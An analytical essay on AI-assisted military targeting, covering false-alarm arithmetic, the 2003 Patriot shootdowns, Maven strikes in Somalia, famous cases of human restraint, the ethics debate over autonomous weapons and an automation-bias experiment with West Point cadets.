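Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a district has 1,000 civilian vehicles and 50 hostile ones, and the software flags 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It produces 45 correct alerts (0.9 × 50) and 50 wrong ones (0.05 × 1,000), so only 47 per cent of the alerts are right. A force that attacked on every alert would hit more civilian vehicles than hostile ones. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise a 90 per cent detection rate, because that figure doesn't include false alarms.

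In general,

share of alerts that are correct = *dh* / (*dh* + *fc*),

where *h* and *c* are the numbers of hostile and civilian vehicles, *d* is the share of hostile vehicles that the software flags, and *f* is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake. To make 90 per cent of the alerts correct in this district, engineers would have to cut *f* from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But if the same software, unimproved, watched a road with 50 hostile vehicles and 10 civilian ones, about 99 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A system that has proved itself against tank columns may therefore do badly in a city, even if it recognises each kind of vehicle equally well in both places.

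The formula also shows why published error rates are hard to compare. Israeli officers reportedly accepted an error rate of about 10 per cent for Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. That rate was the share of marked people who had been marked by mistake, so it does not measure what fraction of all civilians the software would wrongly mark.

Long after the Americans began using Maven in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, it would make 4,000 in a square 20 kilometres on each side. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 67 hours to dismiss them.

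The same arithmetic applies to people. If an analyst caught 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and misjudged 5 per cent of civilian ones, about half of the analyst's alerts would also be wrong. A second check helps if it does not depend on the first. If a reviewer with the same two rates judges the 95 alerts afresh, about 40 of the correct ones and 2 or 3 of the wrong ones will remain. Of those remaining alerts, 94 per cent will be right, but the reviewer will miss four or five more targets.

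### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against both missiles and aircraft, had to tell a few enemy missiles apart from many allied aircraft.

Early on 23 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found that the jet's identification transponder had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery's links to the wider network were not yet working, so it could not check the track with anyone else. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The American crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

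The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an Iraqi radar and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody. On 2 April Patriot computers reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Army of None* recounts that the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, not realising that the system was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as they were. The system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

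In both shootdowns, unlike the one by the Vincennes, the computers misclassified friendly aircraft and people failed to correct them.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its inquiry in 2005. It counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that the Patriots engaged. The batteries made one fatal mistake for about every 20,000 flights, shooting down two friendly aircraft in all. That rate is low, but the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven objects they hit, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The board warned that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very unlikely failure would eventually kill someone.

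### One mistake, many copies

Other batteries running the same software would have been liable to classify a similar track in the same way, because the broad criteria that the Tornado fitted were not specific to one crew.

Suppose 100 buses of a new model each pass through a different checkpoint, and each checkpoint has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking its bus for a military vehicle. If a separate crew decides independently at each checkpoint, about five will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 15 will do so is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose every checkpoint uses a copy of the same program, which either recognises this model or does not. There is a 95 per cent chance that no checkpoint makes the mistake and a 5 per cent chance that all 100 do. The average is five mistakes in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would give the crews and the program the same score, even though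 the program carries a far greater risk of a massacre at every checkpoint at once.

Scharre argues that testing cannot rule this out, because a complex system can interact with its surroundings in too many ways to check. A failure that is unlikely on any given day becomes almost certain over a long enough period. The trigger could be a software error, an unusual environment, or an enemy who has worked out how to fool the program.

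Targeting software may be easy to fool. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a later book by Scharre, describes a test in which engineers spent days training a robot's sensors to detect US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to approach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The software had learned to recognise people walking normally. A human sentry would probably have noticed a moving box. In Ukraine, crews on both sides drape their vehicles in nets and weld metal cages over them, mainly to stop drones, but this also changes the outline that a program has learned. A disguise that works against one copy of a program will probably work against the others until someone retrains them.

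A shared database can spread mistakes in a similar way. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the embassy had moved and planners used a map that still showed its old location. Another map was correct, and someone who had doubts tried to phone but could not reach the right person in time. Manson, discussing the case in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), thinks a connected system could have alerted people sooner, but could also have turned the wrong entry into a strike before anyone had doubts. The school at Minab, which had once been part of a naval base, poses the same problem.

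A large advantage of identical copies is that engineers can correct them all together. When the vendors retrained Maven's algorithms on Russian tanks, every user of the new version benefited, whereas an army has to teach the same lesson to each new group of analysts. Human mistakes are not fully independent either, since many crews may follow the same bad instruction, as American ships in the Gulf did in 1988. An army could reduce the risk of shared errors by comparing programs from several suppliers, though this would help less if they were all trained on the same pictures.

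### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

Even if machines become more accurate than people, whether they kill fewer civilians depends on how often armed forces use them. The table applies invented error rates to the rise from 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000.

| | Strikes | Error rate | Wrongful attacks | Lawful targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| With software | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 980 |
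| With faster software | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 4,900 |

In the second row, the software cuts the error rate by more than half, but the number of wrongful attacks quadruples. To keep that number at five, an armed force that strikes ten times as often needs an error rate one-tenth as high, or 0.5 per cent. At 5,000 strikes, it needs a rate of 0.1 per cent.

An advocate of automation can reply that the rows describe different amounts of fighting. If a force must hit 1,000 lawful targets to win either way, people with a 5 per cent error rate would commit about 53 wrongful attacks over more than ten days, while the software would cause about 20. On this view, the software prevents 33 wrongful attacks and may shorten the war. This argument assumes a fixed list of targets. It fails if faster targeting makes commanders add targets they would otherwise have left alone, and the pressure on headquarters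 during the Iran war to keep producing new targets suggests that this can happen.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Real strikes in Somalia allow a rough comparison. In December 2017, Maven's first algorithms reached Baledogle, an airbase there that US special forces used. Shabibi, working with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) lists the results, and dividing them gives the last row.

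| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and about 19 reflect deadlier ones. The increase in harm per strike could be partly chance. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). If the true rate had not changed, a gap of that size would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

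The counts are uncertain. Airwars gathers local reports of civilian harm and grades how well other evidence supports them. Its *US Forces in Somalia* gives between 91 and 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, in incidents that US forces have confirmed or that Airwars grades as "fair". The 25 and 79 deaths in Shabibi's comparison already add up to 104, so he presumably included weaker or disputed allegations. It is also often unclear who carried out a strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* quotes Airwars as saying that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its strikes there, and that the African Union's force may have carried out some of the strikes.

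The American figures are no more reliable. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in the entire campaign. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which US Africa Command had logged seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, but the command acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

The greatest difficulty is that the rules changed as well as the software. In March 2017 President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without AI. The looser rules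 also began about eight months before Maven arrived, so they cover part of the "before" period, and the comparison does not cleanly separate their effects from those of the software.

It is also unclear how much the troops used Maven. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Some of the strikes in the "after" column must therefore have happened while it was disconnected. The operators later found some use for it, but the number of strikes it contributed to is secret, as Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*.

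Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. The figures support that conclusion, but not the claim that Maven caused the extra deaths. If the software did save some lives, the effect was too small to detect amid everything else that changed.

### What a fair comparison would need

A better test could begin by showing the same recorded footage to analysts working alone, software working alone, and analysts using software. Researchers would randomly choose which analysts got the software. All three groups would have the same supporting information, and the analysts would have only as much time as in a real operation. The group using software matters most for current policy, since Maven's designers intended it to find things for people to check. Scharre expects people and machines together to do better than either alone in most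 circumstances, because the machine adds speed and consistency and the person can adapt to surprises.

The scenes would need a realistic mix of civilians and fighters, or the test would undercount false alarms. Some should come from places and seasons absent from the software's training data, and some should include people trying to fool it. The researchers would count wrongful attacks and missed targets separately, since a program that flagged nothing would never attack a civilian but would miss every target. They would also record whether errors came one at a time or together.

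Past mistakes are a good source of hard cases. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) classified how thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen had led to civilian harm. In one incident, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong location and so attacked civilians and friendly troops. A simple check of coordinates might prevent that error, while a program that excels at recognising lorries might not.

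Comparing error rates also requires knowing the right answer in each case. For recorded footage, this may require investigators who visited the site afterwards, because the footage alone misled the original analysts. If the armed force decides the right answers itself, they will be as biased in its favour as its casualty figures, and both people and machines will appear more accurate than they are.

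To compare the errors of machines and people in real strikes, armed forces would need to record which strikes used AI, what the software's output was and what people did with it. There is little sign that they do so consistently. In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped to identify the targets, according to Airwars. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Asked later about AI's role, Central Command said that it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

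## How does human judgement prevent wrongful killing?

Armed forces keep poor records of the strikes they carry out and almost none of the strikes that someone decided against. A soldier who holds fire because the target might be a farmer leaves no evidence for an investigator. The case for keeping people in targeting therefore relies heavily on a few famous stories.

A person can prevent a wrongful attack by noticing something that changes the meaning of a scene, disbelieving a clear warning, waiting, refusing an order, or holding back for fear of blame. Each of these can also fail, and software could replace some of them more easily than others.

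### Reading the scene

On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew followed two SUVs in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, because they were heading towards American and Afghan troops who expected an attack. Larry Lewis's study for CNA (2018) describes what followed. Over three and a half hours, the vehicles changed direction several times, were joined by a third, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the troops. Helicopters attacked the vehicles anyway. When the pilots saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, they stopped firing and radioed that they might have hit civilians. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

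The pilots had to know what bright clothing means in Afghanistan, and a program that looked only for vehicles and weapons would have missed it. But they used that knowledge late. Analysts watching the drone's video had already told its crew that children were present, and the troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack, never learned of it.

Local knowledge can also mislead. In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. The soldiers knew that Afghan women usually cover their heads, and none of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One also seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles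 and using their headscarves to carry it.

At United Nations talks in 2017, an observer worried that an autonomous weapon could not tell when someone who looked like a fighter was mentally ill. CNA answers that American soldiers in Afghanistan could not always tell either, and in several cases discovered the illness only after killing the person. Ramos wants people to make the decisions in close combat because they can read intentions. The helicopter pilots eventually read intentions, but the soldiers in Kunar did not, and nobody knows which outcome is more common.

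### Disbelieving a clear warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from satellites monitoring American missile fields. An alarm signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and four more launch warnings followed.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct the probable cause of the false alarm. The satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun had lined up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it resembled the glow of a rocket's exhaust. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep out natural light, but near the autumn equinox that angle let in far more of it.

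Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites, which had only recently entered service, and that ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. At first the radar was weak evidence, because it would not yet have detected real missiles. It could give about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites.

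The argument from the small number of missiles was stronger, as an example with invented odds illustrates. Suppose that before the alarm the odds of an American attack that night were 1 to 1,000, and that an alarm is 100 times as likely during an attack as at other times. The alarm raises the odds to 1 to 10. Now suppose that only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number then lowers the odds by a factor of 25, to 1 to 250.

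Engineers could have programmed the computer to make the same calculation, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. Petrov's rule could also have failed, because a small strike aimed at Soviet leaders might have looked much the same from his bunker.

He is often called the man who saved the world, which is probably an overstatement. The computer sent alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed this one. Soviet plans at the time were to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Even the faster option the military was developing would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. According to Chatham House, the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the system for a launch order. That would have been dangerous in such a tense autumn, but further steps would have remained before war.

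Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, whereas Chatham House says he reported the warning to his superiors as a false alarm. The difference matters because if an officer doesn't report his doubts, his superiors see only a warning of five missiles.

Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both judged the evidence by how they expected an attack to unfold. The crew expected an Iranian fighter, which led them to mistake the airliner for one and falsely report that it was descending. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles, so he correctly rejected the computer's warning of five.

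### Waiting

Delay is useful when better information is on its way and the target is likely to stay put. The earlier model, with its probability *p* that a target is lawful, value *B* of a correct strike and harm *C* of a wrongful one, can include waiting. Suppose that waiting would settle the question, but that a lawful target would escape in the meantime with probability *e*. Then

- attacking now is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and
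- waiting is worth *p*(1 − *e*)*B*.

Waiting is better when *e*, the chance that the target escapes, is less than (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pB*), where *p* is the probability that the target is legitimate, *C* is how bad a wrongful attack would be, and *B* is how bad it would be to miss a legitimate target. A commander who is 95 per cent sure, and who considers a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed target, should wait unless the chance of escape is above 47 per cent. One who considers the two errors equally bad should wait only if it is below about 5 per cent. Commanders who agree on all the facts may therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they differ on how bad a wrongful attack would be.

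Checking a target before attacking may not prevent a wrongful killing, because the answer can be wrong. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots near Basra saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was the panels that marked friendly vehicles. It was, but their controller wrongly told them that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked the convoy, which belonged to a British unit, killing one soldier and wounding four.

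Armed forces can also question some of their assumptions in advance. An attack at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 Afghan civilians, by American estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of international forces soon afterwards, put more emphasis on learning what normal daily life looked like around a site before an operation. Planners placed snipers beforehand so that troops would need artillery or bombs less. Civilian casualties caused by his forces fell, and CNA found no apparent harm to the mission or to the troops' own safety. Much else changed in Afghanistan in those years, so the new rules may not explain the whole decline.

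Lewis concludes that human judgement is essential but most effective before anyone is about to fire. This supports keeping people in the targeting cycle, but weakens the argument for requiring a person to make the final decision to fire.

### Refusing an order and fearing blame

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Some soldiers refused to shoot, but others carried on. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between a group of villagers and the soldiers approaching them. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. His radio report helped end the killing.

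Killing on this scale by hand takes many willing people. Suppose that a crime needs everyone in a group to cooperate, and that each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The crime then goes ahead 95 per cent of the time with one person, about 36 per cent with 20 people (0.95²⁰), and less than 8 per cent with 50. Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a commander needs from 50 to one or two. However, this calculation exaggerates the protection, because soldiers under pressure from their comrades do not decide independently, and at My Lai one man's refusal did not stop the man beside him.

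Soldiers can disobey an unlawful order, but the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks they obey far more often. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anything it had identified as civilian, whatever its operator ordered. Arkin's design for a lawful robot would require two people with separate keys to change the stored laws of war.

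A lock that blocks attacks on civilians would be more useful against a rogue sergeant than against a murderous regime. A government that wanted a massacre would presumably choose who could unlock it. It could also leave the lock in place and label its victims as fighters.

Fear of punishment might restrain people who have no scruples about killing, but soldiers who make an ordinary mistake have little to fear, because the law reserves the term "war crime" for deliberate acts and serious negligence. Talbert and Wolfendale argue in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that the phrase "honest errors" wrongly excuses people involved in killing civilians with drones. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites an account of how blame disappears. In that account, the analyst who estimated the casualties feels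 that the commander pressed for a low number, the commander trusted the estimate, and both can blame the intelligence.

Fear can also push people towards firing. The US Navy reprimanded the captain of the Stark, whose crew had not fired at an attacker, and gave a medal to the captain of the Vincennes, who had fired at an airliner. Petrov's superiors investigated him after the false alarm, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for faulty equipment.

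### Sparing a lawful target

Some of the best-known stories of restraint concern people whom the law may have allowed soldiers to kill. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of a talk, Scharre, an Army Ranger before he became an analyst, describes hiding with a sniper team on an Afghan mountaintop near the Pakistani border. *Book review* (Burt, 2018) dates the patrol to 2004. A girl of five or six came out of a village with some goats and walked in a wide loop around the team, looking at them and reporting their position by radio. After she left, Taliban fighters arrived, and the gunfight drew out the whole village, so the team had to leave.

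The soldiers later discussed what to do if it happened again. They thought they might stop the person and search for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl, although Scharre believes the laws of war allowed it because she was taking part in the fighting.

His reading of the law is plausible, since civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but it depends on what the team knew at the time. According to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, the soldiers soon realised she was reporting to the Taliban, but in the talk cited earlier Scharre says they realised it later. If they were still unsure while she was in view, they had to presume she was a civilian.

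Scharre then claims that a machine programmed to obey the laws of war would have killed her. This doesn't follow, because the law permits such attacks but does not require them. An engineer could add a rule against firing on small children. It would be harder to foresee every case that needs such a rule, and to come up with an alternative to shooting her or letting her go, such as searching her for a radio.

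The political philosopher Michael Walzer collected similar cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). At Anzio, in Italy, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant thought they should have shot him, since he could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Walzer also cites the poet Robert Graves, who saw a German bathing behind the lines in the First World War. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man and handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

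The girl and the German at Anzio survived because soldiers spared them at some risk to themselves. Graves did not do the killing himself, but he saved no one. Marshall's figures are too doubtful to establish how often soldiers show mercy like this.

### The stories nobody tells

People remember restraint when it turns out well, and are less likely to tell stories about a soldier who spared a man who went on to kill someone. A soldier who holds fire for no particular reason may never mention it. A collection of stories about restraint therefore cannot show that hesitation is a form of good judgement.

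In this invented example, soldiers have 1,000 people in their sights, of whom 900 are lawful targets and 100 are not.

| How the soldiers behave | Wrongful attacks avoided | Wrongful attacks made | Lawful targets spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire at random, one time in five | 20 | 80 | 180 |
| Hold fire on 60 per cent of the wrong people and 10 per cent of the lawful targets | 60 | 40 | 90 |

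Suppose two armies could each supply 20 true and moving stories about someone who was right not to shoot. In the first army, only 10 per cent of the people soldiers spared were wrong targets, the same share as among all potential targets, so hesitation did not help identify wrong targets. In the second, 40 per cent of those spared were wrong targets. Nobody can say which army is closer to real combat without a count of how often soldiers held fire.

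The same freedom to decide also allows soldiers to murder. Heller cites a list of 20 conflicts, each with more than 1,000 deliberate killings of civilians a year, and infers that soldiers obey criminal orders much more often than they refuse them. He is probably right about wars in which massacres are common, but his evidence is selective too. Comparing obedience with refusal would require counting both, and refusals are harder to count than massacres, which leave graves. A lieutenant can quietly fail to pass on an order without leaving any trace.

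### If machines made fewer mistakes

Even if good records existed and showed that machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, several writers would still object to autonomous weapons, because they think how a person dies matters as well as how many die.

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a person should decide afresh each time whether to take a life. In his view, a machine cannot grasp how serious the decision is, so it treats its victim as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". The philosopher Peter Asaro also argues that no automated system should make the decision to kill, and that the laws of war require combatants to use compassion and judgement. On this view, the victim suffers an indignity even if the machine has identified a lawful target.

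Heller replies that most modern killing already happens without anyone considering the individual victim. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not consider each person below, and artillery crews shell places where they think the enemy might be. Victims also do not know whether a person or a program aimed the missile. In response to Asaro, he points out that the law forbids killing prisoners, the wounded and those who surrender, but does not require soldiers to pity a lawful target.

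The political theorists Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, commenting on his article in 2024, answer that a gunner who cannot see the target still understands what it means to kill a human being and can take responsibility for it. They also doubt that writing a program in advance is morally the same as deciding in the moment.

Anyone who accepts the dignity argument against autonomous weapons should probably worry about much artillery too. The argument can also conflict with the interests of the people it is meant to respect. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, philosophers who share some of Heyns's concerns, concede that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh those concerns. Heyns himself wrote in 2013 that if robots could obey the law better than people, states might have a duty to use them. Dignity then has to be weighed against lives, and its defenders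 have not said how many lives saved would outweigh it.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, objects that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. If a weapon destroys a column of surrendering soldiers, the programmer can say that its behaviour was unpredictable, the commander that he did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow thinks it is wrong to fight with weapons that could leave nobody responsible. But in *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted. He also claims that these weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy, or convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) disputes that they differ from accepted weapons in this way.

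Heller argues that a responsibility gap counts against machines only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. A commander who deliberately uses a robot to murder civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. If no one is guilty when a machine mistakes a car for a tank, the same is true when a soldier honestly makes that mistake.

"Larger" can refer here to the number of unpunished attacks or to their share of all wrongful attacks. Suppose soldiers make 100 wrongful attacks and courts can hold someone responsible for 5 of them. Machines replace the soldiers and make 40, and nobody can be held responsible for any. The number of unpunished attacks falls from 95 to 40, but their share rises from 95 to 100 per cent. Someone who wants fewer deaths will prefer the machines, but someone who thinks victims' families are owed an answer may not.

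Bo objects that Heller treats the present gap as fixed, when states could narrow it by investigating more and changing the law. She also warns that the wrong person may be blamed. As control of airliners shifted to automated systems, pilots were still held responsible for some accidents. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes rules that assign accountability to people when investigators cannot establish individual fault. That would give families someone to hold to account, but it might punish an officer who had done nothing wrong.

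Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, defends the freedom not to pull the trigger. He would oppose even a robot that obeyed the laws of war perfectly, because it could not choose mercy at the point of firing, as a soldier can. Heller doubts that this freedom does much good. Mercy is rare, it cannot prevent mistaken killings, and the German spared at Anzio may have gone on to shoot prisoners. If many soldiers refused to kill lawful targets, their army would lose, perhaps to an aggressor. However, Heller's claim that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers fire when permitted is no better documented than Marshall's figures.

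Leveringhaus accepts that mercy is sometimes wrong, for example towards a militia about to commit a massacre. But Heller overlooks a practical side of his argument. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan could stop because they were still free to act when the bright clothes came into view. A commander can show mercy before activating an autonomous weapon, but not in response to something that appears only just before the strike.

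### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Heller objects that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. He draws on decades of psychology to argue that no such soldier exists. People anchor on first impressions, look for evidence that confirms them and rely on stereotypes, and they do all this more when tired or afraid. Training in statistical reasoning has helped with simple tasks, but researchers have not fully tested it in settings as complex as combat.

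Schwarz and Renic deny that critics of autonomous weapons believe in an ideal soldier. They write that the laws of war were designed for flawed people, and that Heller has compared these people with an ideal machine. Some of Heller's evidence supports this criticism, because it comes from tests that involved no smoke, camouflage or gunfire. As evidence that computers can recognise objects, he cites a Chinese company whose software sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy. He also cites a figure of nearly 95 per cent for telling real guns from fake ones, which Schwarz and Renic trace to a promotional video for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

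Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that companies' claims deserve suspicion. His position is that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of fighting only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law there at least as well as soldiers do. He expects autonomous weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks that for close fighting in dense cities it may take decades or never happen.

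He adds that the critics' objections to machines apply to soldiers too. No army can train its people for every situation, and no exercise can reproduce the fear of death, whereas a machine can practise without rest and feels no fear. His point about fear is fair, but even a million practice runs will not prepare a machine for girls who carry grass in their headscarves if the simulation leaves them out.

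Heller also argues that much of the law depends on what an attacker can see, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands, so a machine need not read minds. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that critics misread the law, which in its view regulates how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves. Bo replies that distinguishing civilians requires judging context as well as recognising objects. Heller's argument is strongest when the enemy wears uniforms. In Afghanistan the enemy wore none, and the soldiers in Kunar went wrong by relying on what they could see. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

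Heller's standard is better, since a fair comparison must use soldiers as they are. But Schwarz and Renic are more persuasive on the evidence, because there is still very little to support his forecast that machines will do better than those soldiers. The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to, because if a state must prove that a weapon meets Heller's test before using it, the test would for now keep autonomous weapons out of city fighting, where his critics fear them most.

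### Time, information and permission

Restraint needs some time, but the people who had the most time did not always do best.

| Case | Time to decide | Did the crucial fact reach the people deciding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Less than four minutes | No, although the ship's computer had the right altitude | 290 people died |
| Basra, 2003 | Enough to ask a controller | No, the controller was wrong | One soldier died and four were wounded |
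| Uruzgan, 2010 | Three and a half hours | No, the report of children stopped at the drone crew | 23 civilian casualties |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Yes, he could see that there were only five missiles | He judged the alarm false |
| Scharre, 2004 | Long enough to watch her walk around them | Yes, they could see a small child | The team did not shoot |

These five cases suggest that extra time helps little unless the decision-maker learns a fact in that time that could change the decision. They are too few to prove a rule, and they are famous partly because of how they ended. Software could help by sending the analysts' report of children directly to the troops on the ground.

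Everyone in the table was free to hold fire, so the table cannot show what happens without that freedom. The captain of the frigate Sides judged the Iranian airliner harmless and had a radio, but he did not speak up. At My Lai, soldiers who refused to shoot could not stop the others, but Thompson could intervene because he had a helicopter and a crew willing to point their guns at Americans. People who are allowed to refuse therefore also need a way to halt an attack while someone checks, and some protection if they halt one by mistake. Officers may not use their authority to refuse if they expect an inquiry whenever a target escapes but none when a good-faith strike kills the wrong people.

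## Is a person who approves a machine's advice still judging?

In most AI-assisted targeting today, software proposes a target and a person approves or rejects it. Armed forces cite this arrangement as evidence that people still decide. Suppose an analyst working without the software would have noticed that a supposed fighter was a farmer. Having the analyst approve targets protects the farmer only if the analyst still notices after the software has labelled the man a fighter.

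A person who must approve a machine's advice can err by following bad advice (automation bias) or rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which the person acts on a false alert, and errors of omission, in which the person overlooks something because no alert came.

When software recommends an attack, automation bias can cause a wrongful attack and algorithm aversion can cause a missed target. The effects are reversed when software warns against attacking, so a crew that rejected a correct warning could shoot down an airliner. Someone who approves everything never shows algorithm aversion, and someone who rejects everything never shows automation bias, so a study has to measure both failures to find out whether people are judging.

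### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues measured both in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, in which they had ten or seven seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In each round they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed team member, and could then keep their answer or change it.

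The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and its advice was either right or wrong. This gave eight conditions, plus a ninth in which no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

To measure the two failures, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed the AI's advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these trials (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). The researchers counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of their trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which is no real difference.

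The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all trials, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, people followed it at about twice those rates. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the AI in 8.3 per cent of the trials where its advice was wrong, and civilians in 18.2 per cent.

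The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret, because they seem to include people who already agreed with the AI. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials would have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of these, or 89 per cent, as rejections. But the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these cases they had probably already given the right answer. If their first answers were as accurate in the real rounds, about 59 of the 258 needed correcting and the cadets corrected about 29, so they would have ignored useful advice about half the time. Their first answers were probably worse under time pressure, in which case they ignored a larger share of the useful advice.

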